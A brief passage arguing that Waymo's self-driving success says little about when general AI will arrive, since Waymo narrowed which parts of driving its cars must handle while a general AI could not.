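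The comparison with driving doesn't show when general AI will arrive. Waymo got its cars onto the road by choosing which parts of driving they had to handle, and a general AI would by definition have to handle the parts Waymo left out.
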